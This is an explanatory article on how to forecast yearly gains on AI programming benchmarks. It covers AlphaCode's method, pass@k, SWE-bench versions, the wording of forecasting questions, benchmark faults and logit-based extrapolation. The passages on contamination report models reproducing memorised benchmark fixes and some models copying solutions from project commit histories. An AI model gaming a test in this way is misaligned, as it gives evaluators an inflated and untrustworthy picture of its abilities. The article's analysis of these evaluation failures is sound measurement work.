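# Forecasting yearly gains on AI programming benchmarks: success rates, compute per solved problem and training cost

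## The three quantities and the 2022 AlphaCode forecast

A programming benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic check, usually a batch of tests that the submitted code must pass. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems that write code, and some also try to predict scores a year ahead. Three quantities are worth predicting: the success rate, which is the share of problems a system solves under stated rules; the computation or money used per solved problem; and the cost of training the system.

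In February 2022, Craig Gidney, a quantum-computing researcher at Google, gave probabilities for improvement in all three quantities. He did so in comment 92 on *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, a blog post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson marvelled at AlphaCode, a code-writing system that the AI company DeepMind had announced earlier that month. Gidney gave a 90% probability that "next year they'll be able to solve a larger proportion of problems", 70% that they would do it with "less marginal computational effort per problem than today", and 55% that they would do it "with less total training cost". In his wording, "do it" refers to solving a larger proportion of problems, so the second and third predictions also require a higher success rate.

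He was answering a commenter, Akshat Mahajan, who thought the excitement was misplaced. Mahajan called AlphaCode a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate device that works only in the conditions its builders have prepared, and said that only a lack of hardware and money had kept anyone from building it twenty years earlier. He thought real progress requires an account of how input becomes output, because that tells you what to change next. Aaronson replied that machine translation and voice recognition had changed the world without anyone understanding them in detail, and that Euler, too, had got correct results by methods of questionable rigour. Mahajan answered that Euler's methods were at least intelligible, so other people could build on them. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, reminded him more of Bohr's model of the atom, a set of arbitrary rules that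 worked for hydrogen but that nobody could extend to other atoms until a proper theory came along.

Gidney treated this as a prediction. If deep learning gives researchers no basis for building further, the field should stall, but he pointed out that every year it kept building on its own results. He used the three probabilities to project that record forward. A higher score alone would be weak evidence against Mahajan's view, since he had already granted that money and hardware produce results. A higher score with less computation per problem, or from a cheaper training run, is harder for him to explain because it requires a better method. This argument works only if one counts operations, since cheaper chips would also lower the cost in dollars. Gidney did not make the argument explicitly, but it makes the two less confident numbers the more informative part of his forecast.

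### How AlphaCode worked

AlphaCode was built for programming contests, where competitors get five to ten problems and about three hours, and a server runs each submitted program against hidden tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, illustrate the format with a problem called "Backspace" from Codeforces, a popular contest site. The program receives two strings, s and t. A typist goes through s letter by letter and may press Backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last remaining typed letter, if there is one. The program must decide whether the typist can end up with t. If s is "ababa", the answer is yes for "ba" and no for "bb". The problem statement supplies a few such cases with their answers, called example tests. The strings can run to 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds, so it can't try every combination of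 keypresses. AlphaCode's solution compares the strings from the end. Where the letters match it moves on, and where they differ it drops two letters from s, the one that Backspace replaced and the one that Backspace deleted.

Getting to a program like that took several steps.

1. DeepMind trained a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, on 715 GB of public code in twelve languages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model saw the first part of a file and learned to predict the rest. The largest version had 41 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
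2. The team then fine-tuned the model, which means that they continued its training on a smaller and more specialised set: 13,328 contest problems, each with hundreds of human submissions on average. Many of those submissions were wrong, so the training text labelled each one as correct or incorrect. When the team later ran the model on a new problem, the prompt always asked for a correct one.
3. For each new problem the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The prompts carried random difficulty ratings and topic tags, which made the programs more varied.
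4. Ordinary software ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of them. On roughly a tenth of the problems not one program survived.
5. One per cent of a million is still ten thousand, so the system grouped the survivors by behaviour. A separate model invented more test inputs, and programs that gave the same outputs on them went into the same cluster.
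6. The system submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Li and colleagues suggest that large clusters are the better bet because correct programs tend to agree, while wrong ones can go wrong in many ways. The problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed all the hidden tests.

Ernest Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, called the result astonishing but cautioned that the method depends completely on the example tests. He thought the success rate would drop by a factor of about 100 without them, while human contestants would mostly manage. He also thought it reasonable to expect that the number of samples needed would grow exponentially with the length of the program. If 20 lines take a million samples, 200 lines might take $10^{60}$. Davis said that only an experiment could settle this, and his calculation assumes that later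 systems would still guess whole programs in a single attempt.

### Two headline scores that measure different things

DeepMind's best success rate was 34.2%, or about 40 problems solved in a validation set of 117 Codeforces problems, all published after the training data ended. The rate is measured as 10@k, the share of problems that a system solves when it generates k programs per problem but may submit at most 10. Here k was a million. With k at 100,000, the score was 31.8% on the validation set and 29.6% on a separate test set of 165 later problems. Li and colleagues attribute that gap to a different mix of problems and to some overfitting, meaning that their choices had come to suit the validation problems. The 29.6% is therefore less affected by overfitting than the 34.2%, though it was measured with a tenth as many programs per problem.

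The other headline figure is AlphaCode's average rank in simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. It placed in the top 54.3% on average, meaning that about 54% of participants did better. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) described this as "approximately the level of the median competitor". AlphaCode's results ranged from the top 20.9% in one contest to the top 73.9% in another.

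AlphaCode's success rate and its contest rank measure different things, so a summary such as "solves a third of the problems, about as well as a middling human" conflates them. The success rate is the share of a set of problems that the system solves, while the rank compares it with the other contestants. If next year's contestants are stronger, an unchanged AlphaCode will solve just as many problems but place lower. Rank also depends on penalties for slow and incorrect submissions. Li and colleagues had to estimate the time penalties, and the average rank ranges from the top 48.4% under the most favourable assumptions to the top 77.2% under the least favourable. No formula converts one figure into the other, and improvement means a higher success rate but a lower rank percentage. Gidney's phrase, a larger "proportion of problems", points to the success rate.

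One advantage of the rank is that Codeforces has better tests. Li and colleagues took 50 CodeContests problems that a smaller model had solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand. They found that 4% of the programs were wrong, and 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest's limits. So the 34.2% is probably somewhat too high.

Many other papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs is correct. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, generate a larger number n of programs per problem instead, count the c that pass, and ask what fraction of all possible groups of k would contain at least one of them:

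$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then average this over the problems. If 50 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.948. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.94 for the same case, which matches the shortcut $1-(1-0.25)^{10}$. Chen and colleagues warn against that shortcut because it is biased, though the difference here is small.

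For any k above 10, pass@k sets a ceiling on 10@k, since it measures success when the system may submit every program it writes. The success rate can be much lower when the system has to choose which programs to submit. A version of Codex with extra training wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems when it had 100 tries at each. When Chen and colleagues picked only the program to which the model assigned the highest probability, the figure was 44.5%. A forecast of "the score" could refer to either measure.

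### Contest problems and repository repairs

"Backspace" is typical of one of the two main kinds of programming benchmark, in which each problem is self-contained and exactly stated, and the answer is a short program written from scratch. APPS, from 2021, has 10,000 such problems, half for training and half for testing, at three levels of difficulty. On a single try, Codex solved 4.14% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level ones. The tests in APPS are weak. In a hand check of 50 problems that an AlphaCode model had apparently solved, 60% of the accepted programs were wrong. DeepMind assembled CodeContests for AlphaCode and included extra tests to reduce such errors. LiveCodeBench, from 2024, keeps adding newly published contest problems with their dates, so testers can limit scoring to problems published after a model's training data ends.

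In the other kind, an AI system has to repair a real piece of software. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294, each of which resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. One task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user reported that the function `separability_matrix`, which works out which outputs of a model depend on which inputs, gave wrong answers when one compound model sat inside another. The developers fixed this by changing a single line, which had filled part of a table with ones instead of copying in the values already computed. The AI system gets the user's report and the whole code base, and must produce an edit that makes the failing tests pass without breaking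 the others.

The average code base in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines, and the average reference fix touches about 33 of them, so most of the difficulty lies in finding where to make the change. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. That figure depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and prompts and sets its retries and limits during a test. This harness used a keyword search to choose which files to show the model. When Jimenez and colleagues instead gave Claude 2 the files that the real fix had edited, it resolved 4.8%. The 4.8% isn't a fair score, because telling the model which files to edit gives away part of the answer, but it shows how much a result can change with the same model and problems.

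*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests, vague problem descriptions and awkward software set-ups among SWE-bench's faults. These led OpenAI to work with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified. Scores on Verified and on the full set are different quantities, so a forecast has to specify which one it predicts.

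### Why the three quantities need separate forecasts

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Like training compute, it is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Dividing the total by the number of problems the system tried gives compute per attempted problem, and dividing it by the number solved gives compute per solved problem. The number of programs a system writes can serve as a rough proxy for FLOP. AlphaCode's best validation run used a million programs per attempted problem and, at a success rate of 34.2%, about 2.9 million per solved problem. By this measure, a successor that wrote 1.5 million programs per problem and solved twice the share would use 50% more compute per attempted problem but 25% less per solved problem. Training cost is the computation or money needed to produce the model, and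 it depends heavily on whether one counts earlier base models, failed experiments and staff.

A developer can raise the score by spending more on either training or sampling. The same Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each and 70.2% with a hundred, which required no extra training but about a hundred times the sampling. With one try each, a version with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%, while the 28.8% came from the version with 12 billion. A better model may need fewer tries, so a rise in training cost can reduce the compute per problem, and a developer can also sample more from last year's model instead of training a new one. A higher score is therefore very little evidence of how either training cost or compute per problem changed. Better methods can lower one without raising the other much. On AlphaCode's validation set, the 41-billion-parameter model reached 31.8%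 from 100,000 programs per problem with clustering, but needed a million without it. Clustering needs its own model and test runs, so the total compute fell by less than tenfold. Gidney's 70% forecast depended on this sort of improvement, while his 90% forecast required only that somebody spend more.

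## Writing a prediction that can be proved wrong

Nobody could settle Gidney's three predictions as he wrote them, because honest readers could disagree about what several of his words cover. A forecaster fixes this by turning each prediction into a question with resolution rules, which state in advance what counts as each outcome. The rules are good enough if two strangers with the same public records would resolve the question the same way. One outcome can't refute a probability of 70%, since things with a 30% chance do happen, but it can settle the question. Anyone can then score the forecaster over many such questions.

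The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold have both hosted questions about programming benchmarks. Metaculus pools volunteers' probability estimates, while Manifold users trade on outcomes, mostly with play money. The questions, and the complaints traders left under them, show where wording goes wrong.

### What the question has to pin down

A prediction needs to specify the benchmark's version as well as its name. Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) opened in the same month that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, and somebody later added "Edit: Verified version" to its title. The edit matters because scores on the two versions can differ widely. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the open-source harness Agentless scored 16% on the full SWE-bench and about twice that on the new subset. Testers also don't always run all 500 Verified problems.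 Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research institute leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI calculates that its own omission could move a score by at most 3.2 points and expects far less in practice, so the omission matters only if the score is very close to the prediction's threshold.

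The question also has to specify whose systems count and what counts as one system. Manifold's *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%* is a market on CodeContests, the benchmark DeepMind built for AlphaCode. AlphaCode used one model to write programs and another to invent test inputs, so a strict reader could disqualify it as not "a single model". The market's creator also didn't specify whether to use the validation or test problems, and AlphaCode's scores on the two differed. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* uses the better phrase "single model or system" and bans ensembles of different approaches, though someone would still have to decide when a system becomes an ensemble.

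The CodeContests market clearly states how many attempts are allowed. It uses 10@k, meaning ten submissions chosen from k generated programs, with no limit on k. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), a question about the hardest problems in APPS, has "on its first try" in the title, which rules out ten submissions. It is less clear whether the phrase also rules out a system that writes a million programs in private, tests them on the examples in the problem statement and submits one.

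AI Digest, which runs yearly surveys of forecasts about AI, asked in its *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) what the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be by the end of 2025. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* reproduces the rules for this question. A system counts if it has no systematic unfair advantage over human engineers. This excludes pass@k, because an engineer fixing a real bug can't run the benchmark's hidden tests on several versions and keep whichever passes. It also excludes internet access if the humans had none. Tools, elaborate harnesses and retries that the system judges for itself are all allowed.

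A label such as "unassisted" needs a definition. On SWE-bench it originally meant that nobody had told the model which files to edit. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of issues under that condition and 4.8% when it was given the files. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) uses the label in its title, and Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* uses an equivalent phrase. In March 2024 Cognition announced that its coding agent, Devin, had resolved 13.86% of issues unassisted. One trader called the figure misleading because Cognition had tested only part of the benchmark, and another Manifold comment quotes the company's explanation that it had used a random 25% of the issues. A sample of that size, about 570 issues, gives a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way. The score was therefore precise enough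 to settle the Manifold market's thresholds of 4% and 8%, but it would have been a poor basis for settling one at 13%. The market's creator had no rule for partial runs and had to decide after the fact.

Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* allows "Unlimited" compute, while AI Digest limits the AI system to as much compute as a human's wages for the same task would buy. AI Digest's cap is closer to what an employer cares about, but whoever resolves the question needs numbers to apply it. Developers hired by OpenAI to screen SWE-bench estimated that 196 of the Verified problems would take less than 15 minutes to fix and 45 would take more than an hour. At an assumed wage of \$100 an hour, the cap would be under \$25 for each easy problem and over \$100 for each hard one. If an AI developer publishes only a score, outsiders can't check whether its system stayed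 under the cap. A fixed cap in dollars per problem, with a rule for undisclosed costs, would be cruder but easier to enforce.

A prediction also needs a source for the score. AI Digest named itself, which leaves little to dispute as long as people trust it. The rules of the 95% market allow the official leaderboard, "a peer-reviewed paper on arXiv" or "another credible source". But arXiv is a preprint server that doesn't carry out peer review, and "another credible source" could be nearly anything. This is risky because sources can report different scores for the same model, depending on the harness. It is safer to rank the sources and use the second only if the first has no figure.

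A prediction should specify which date counts, because a developer may run a test in December, announce the result in January and appear on a leaderboard in March. The publication date is usually best because outsiders can verify it. Brackets also need clear boundaries. The creator of the CodeContests market had to add a note that "2024-2025" meant after the start of 2024 and before the start of 2025, and AI Digest specified that a score exactly on a boundary goes to the higher bracket. The date of each forecast should also be recorded. OpenAI announced its o3 model midway through AI Digest's survey, and people who answered afterwards were generally more bullish.

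Finally, the rules have to cover what happens if the benchmark, its scores or the forecasting site disappear. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy* (2022), a question about the easiest problems in APPS, was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026. Under its rules, the market on the top Verified score would have resolved to the 2024 score of about 62.2% if nobody had reported a new one. Manifold shut down its cash markets in early 2025 and settled the one on its copy of AI Digest's question before the answer was known, while the play-money version continued.

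### Threshold, date or number

A yes/no question with a threshold is the easiest kind to resolve, but it reveals little about what score the forecaster expects. Someone who gives a 90% chance that the score will exceed 50% may expect 55% or 95%. Asking about several thresholds reveals more, provided that the probabilities are consistent. At one point, traders on Manifold gave a 95% chance that an AI system would resolve at least half of SWE-bench by 2028 and a 97% chance that one would resolve at least 60%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any system that resolves 60% has also resolved half.

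A forecast can also predict the date on which a system first crosses a threshold. Forecasters typically give quartiles, the dates by which they think there is a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that this will have happened. In one snapshot of Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), these were March 2025, September 2025 and July 2026. This form suits someone who cares about a particular level of ability, but one lucky or faulty score can settle the question permanently, so the question needs a rule for scores that a developer later corrects.

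A question about when something will happen also needs an answer for "never". The last option on the CodeContests market runs from 2032 to never. The options on the 95% market stop at 2032, so someone who thinks 95% is impossible has no option to buy. If no system has reached 95% by then, the question resolves as "Not Applicable", so the prices are probabilities that assume some system will get there in time.

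A forecast of next year's success rate is most informative as a number with quantiles. Forecasters on Metaculus's unassisted question put the quartiles at about 29.4%, 30.9% and 34.8%, so they saw a 50% chance that the best score would fall between the first and third. Such a range also gives rough yes/no forecasts, such as a 25% chance that the score would exceed 34.8%. The range should have open ends so that forecasters can assign some probability to surprisingly low or high scores.

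Compute per solved problem and training cost can change by a factor of ten or a hundred, while a success rate must stay between 0 and 100%. For these two quantities, a forecaster can give quantiles for the ratio of next year's value to this year's. Predicting that compute per problem will fall then means predicting a ratio below 1.

### Gidney's predictions as three questions

Gidney made yes/no predictions, with AlphaCode's results as the thresholds. The first unclear word is "they". Gidney introduced the numbers in Aaronson's comment section by predicting that "they will continue to make progress on AlphaCode", which sounds like DeepMind. But he was defending deep learning as a field, and a better system from another company would have supported his argument just as well. The first prediction is much more likely to come true if anyone's system counts.

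"Next year" could mean the next twelve months, which end in February 2023, or the calendar year 2023, which ends ten months later. A successor announced in autumn 2023 would count only under the second reading.

A prediction that a system will solve "a larger proportion of problems" needs to specify a set of problems and a number to beat. AlphaCode's 29.6% on the test set is a better choice than its 34.2% on the validation set, which is more affected by overfitting. Whichever figure is used, the baseline for compute has to come from the same run. Otherwise a successor could beat the 29.6%, which took 100,000 programs per problem, while using less compute than the run with a million per problem, and seem to have improved on both success rate and compute.

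"Less marginal computational effort per problem" is also ambiguous. "Marginal" means the extra effort for one more problem, which excludes training. "Per problem" could mean per problem attempted or per problem solved, and the answers can differ when the success rate rises. "Attempted" is the more natural reading, since a system spends effort on every problem it tries. "Total training cost" seems to include training the base model. Otherwise, a team could fine-tune a huge existing model for a day and report a tiny cost.

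With those choices made, the predictions become:

1. By 28 February 2023, will DeepMind publish a new system with a 10@k success rate above 29.6% on the CodeContests test set, for any k?
2. Did the first such system use less inference compute, in FLOP, per attempted problem than AlphaCode did in the run that scored 29.6%?
3. Did the first such system take fewer FLOP to train than AlphaCode, counting the base model and fine-tuning but not failed experiments or staff?

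A second version of question 2 would replace "attempted" with "solved". For all three questions, the system's training data must end before the first test problem appeared, and the system may not use the internet. If DeepMind stops using CodeContests, question 1 resolves yes if the new system beats AlphaCode on another set of contest problems that DeepMind ran both systems on. If DeepMind doesn't publish the FLOP count, the resolver estimates it from the size of the model and the amount of text the model processed, and voids the question if those figures are missing too.

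Dropping questions when a company doesn't publish its computing bill will bias the remaining ones towards yes, because a company is more likely to publish a bill that has fallen than one that has risen. But counting missing figures as a no would penalise forecasters for a company's secrecy.

The rewritten questions are also narrower than what Gidney wrote. An increase from 29.6% to 30.2%, about one problem out of 165, would count as a yes, which fits his word "larger" but may be luck. A cheaper system that DeepMind published a month after the first one would not count. The best remedy is to show the forecaster the questions before the outcome is known, because afterwards everyone has a motive to prefer one reading.

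### How likely all three are together

Gidney gave no probability that all three would come true, and nobody can work it out from his three numbers alone. They do set limits. If the predictions are three separate events, the first fails 10% of the time, the second 30% and the third 45%. At worst the failures never coincide, so at least one occurs 85% of the time and all three predictions hold in the remaining 15%. At best they overlap completely, and the chance is 55%, that of the least likely prediction. If the events are independent, it is

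$$0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.55 \approx 0.35.$$

Taken literally, though, Gidney's second and third predictions also require a higher success rate, so all three fail in a year without one. The second and third predictions' 30% and 45% chances of failing therefore include the first prediction's 10%. That leaves 20 and 35 percentage points for cases where the success rate rises but the second or third prediction fails. The chance that all three hold is at least 90 − 20 − 35 = 35%. If the two savings are independent once the success rate has risen, it is 0.70 × 0.55 / 0.90, or about 43%.

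The forecast can be read in a third way, in which both probabilities depend on the models solving more problems. If they do, there is a 70% chance that it takes less compute and a 55% chance that it takes less training.

| Meaning of the 70% and the 55% | Lowest | With independence | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of separate events | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| Chances of a higher score and a saving | 35% | 43% | 55% |
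| Chances of a saving, given a higher score | 22.5% | 35% | 49.5% |

In the last two rows, the questions are assumed to be independent once the score has risen. The second row applies if, under the resolution rules, questions 2 and 3 resolve to "no" when no better system appears, and the third applies if they are void in that case.

Falls in training cost and in compute per solved problem are probably not independent. A better method can reduce both, which raises the chance that they fall together. But a developer can also train a model longer so that it needs fewer attempts, which raises training cost while reducing compute per solved problem. If the combination matters, it is better to ask for its probability directly.

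### How benchmarks break

A forecast a year ahead covers much of a benchmark's useful life. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks become saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best systems, within months, and that very good ones last a year or two. Faulty problems can limit the score even before a benchmark is saturated. Early in 2025 a trader on Manifold argued that the outcome of AI Digest's question was starting to depend on how many Verified problems were wrong. He thought the best score would probably exceed 90% if 3% of the problems were wrong, but probably wouldn't if 7% were. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

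OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one problem asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request. A programmer who solves the problem but calls the function something else fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described one of them but tested all three.

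Of the 138 audited problems, 82 (59.4%) are faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. A system that solved everything except those 82 problems would score 83.6%. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit ones that its model kept failing, and those are probably more likely to have faulty tests. The 16% is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

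OpenAI also found signs of contamination, meaning that a model had been trained on the problems or their solutions. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem benchmark. While working on one of them, the model recalled that version 4.1 of Django, a web framework, had introduced a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the problem description didn't clearly specify. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models on each problem, with up to 15 turns of prompts. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some fixes or descriptions from memory. Gemini needed only a problem's ID to produce the fix with the exact line numbers. GPT-5 was given the solutions and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. The company published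 examples but no count, so the effect can't be subtracted from a score.

This makes AI Digest's contamination clause hard to apply. Under the clause, scores were to be "adjusted or disqualified" if contamination had substantially increased them, but there was no formula for the adjustment. A strict resolver who accepted OpenAI's findings might have had to disqualify every leading model. A better rule is to use problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* (the International Olympiad in Informatics) requires the most recent olympiad, no internet access and no training data from after the contest. LiveCodeBench's problems are dated, so a benchmark forecast can use the same rule.

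OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. A day later, a post titled *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong. In the discussion, one participant reported a full audit in which 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, because the issue was ambiguous or the tests demanded things like exact class names. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), announced that the center was also moving its public dashboard from Verified to Pro. A forecasting question that relied only on that dashboard for Verified scores would have lost its source.

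In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks this closely, so the true number may be higher.

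Faults in Pro can raise or lower a score. Some tests are so lax that they pass incomplete fixes. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. By the agents' count, the other broken tasks make up 23.3% of the benchmark. If all of those were impossible, no system could score above 76.7%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%. Some of them must therefore be passable, either by a lucky guess or by knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives evidence for the second explanation. It reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

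Epoch AI guards against such copying on Verified by blocking network access and deleting all history after the date of the issue. However, on 12 February 2026 it made major changes to its harness, test environments and limits on the amount of text a model may process, and the same models then scored significantly higher. Epoch AI re-ran the most important models and now shows only the new results by default. This keeps its chart consistent, but a forecaster who used the old scores as a baseline in 2025 will find the new ones when the question resolves. A question based on these scores should name the harness version, or require the same tester to re-run last year's best model under the new conditions.

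No later audit had restored confidence in either benchmark by the autumn. In September 2026 Epoch AI labeled Verified "Flawed", and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA as strong contenders to replace the SWE-bench family. A question writer can handle such turnover by naming a successor in advance, voiding the question, or keeping the old benchmark as it stood on the opening day. A successor has a different scale, so last year's score can't serve as a baseline. If the question is voided, the forecast is never scored. Keeping the old version is usually best for a one-year forecast because the benchmark then has the same faults at the start and end of the year, but somebody has to agree beforehand to run the leading models on it if their developers no longer do. Contamination can still grow during the year.

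Sound rules also don't ensure that the score means what people think it means. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would be good enough for real projects. It hired four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues, and 265 of those patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches were written by humans. They judged the patches as they would in their normal work, except that they ignored missing tests and could not run the projects' usual automatic checks.

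The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the bug.

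METR also checked whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a patch for only one of the issues. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular failing patches were good enough to merge. Most of those patches may have been bad anyway, and 27 issues is a small sample.

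METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The more important result for forecasters, if it holds, is that the score under human review also rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best of their time. A forecaster who wants to predict how useful AI programmers will be next year should therefore make the prediction about maintainers' decisions and pay for the reviews needed to check it.

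## Forecasting the success rate from past scores

The simplest way to forecast next year's success rate is to measure how fast the record has been rising and assume that it will keep rising at that pace. The method has six steps:

1. Collect the record scores and their dates, all for one version of the benchmark under one set of rules.
2. Transform the scores so that steady progress looks like a straight line.
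3. Fit a line to the transformed scores and extend it to the target date.
4. Set a ceiling, the highest score that faults in the benchmark allow, and refit the line if the ceiling is below 100%.
5. Put an interval around the result and make it wider than the fit alone suggests.
6. Convert everything back into percentages.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) applies a version of this method to SWE-bench Verified. For the first step, when the release date is the input, it counts a model as a record-holder if no earlier model scored higher. This rule excludes models that scored low because their developers wanted them small and cheap. But the record can never fall, so a lucky high score stands until a later model beats it.

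Keeping the rules constant is harder because developers choose their own harnesses. CAIS deals with this for SWE-bench Pro by running models as old as GPT-4o, from 2024, in a single set-up. It checked the set-up by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for the newer GPT-5.4.

### Why forecasters use logits

A straight line in percentage points soon leaves the range of possible scores. The record score on the original SWE-bench rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 20% in August 2024, or about 1.8 points a month. A line with that slope is below zero two months before its start and eventually passes 100%.

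The usual remedy is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, 88% of 2 and 95% of 3. A straight line in logits becomes an S-curve in percentages, which approaches 0% and 100% but never reaches them. A logit $z$ corresponds to a success rate of $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Forecasting with the logit assumes that the odds of success grow by the same factor every year. Going from 50% to 73% should therefore take about as long as going from 95% to 98%. This is reasonable if the difficulty of the problems follows a bell-shaped distribution and the ability of the best system rises steadily. The success rate then rises slowly through the few easy problems, quickly through the many medium ones and slowly again through the few hard ones. If a benchmark had a clump of very hard problems, the success rate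 would stall when the best system reached them, and a logit forecast would not predict this.

Logits also magnify small differences at the extremes. On a benchmark with 500 problems, solving one more adds 0.008 logits at a score of 50% but about 0.05 at 96%. Scores of 0% or 100% have no finite logit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that a benchmark far too hard or too easy for a group of models can't distinguish between them.

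### SWE-bench Verified in 2025

OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o when it released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In December 2024 the company announced o3, which scored 71.7%. The logits are −0.70 and 0.93, a gain of 1.63 in four months. Twelve more months at that pace would add 4.89, which takes the logit to 5.82 and the forecast for December 2025 to 99.7%. (The same exercise in percentage points gives 187%.)

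The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI. Its logit is 1.44, so the year's gain was 0.51 logits, about a tenth of what the line implied. The forecast was 19 points too high, while a forecast of no progress would have been only 9 points too low.

The fit rests on two scores four months apart. A line always fits two points exactly, so they can't show how much scores scatter around the trend. The two models also differ in type. GPT-4o answers directly, while o3 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the line therefore assumes that an improvement like the switch to reasoning models will happen every four months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits separate components for base models and reasoning, and concludes that the forecast depends on whether one expects another breakthrough of similar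 size.

The two scores also came from different harnesses. OpenAI had run GPT-4o in the best of several open-source harnesses. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, a better harness raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 28.3%. That gain of 2.65 logits is larger than the whole rise from GPT-4o to o3.

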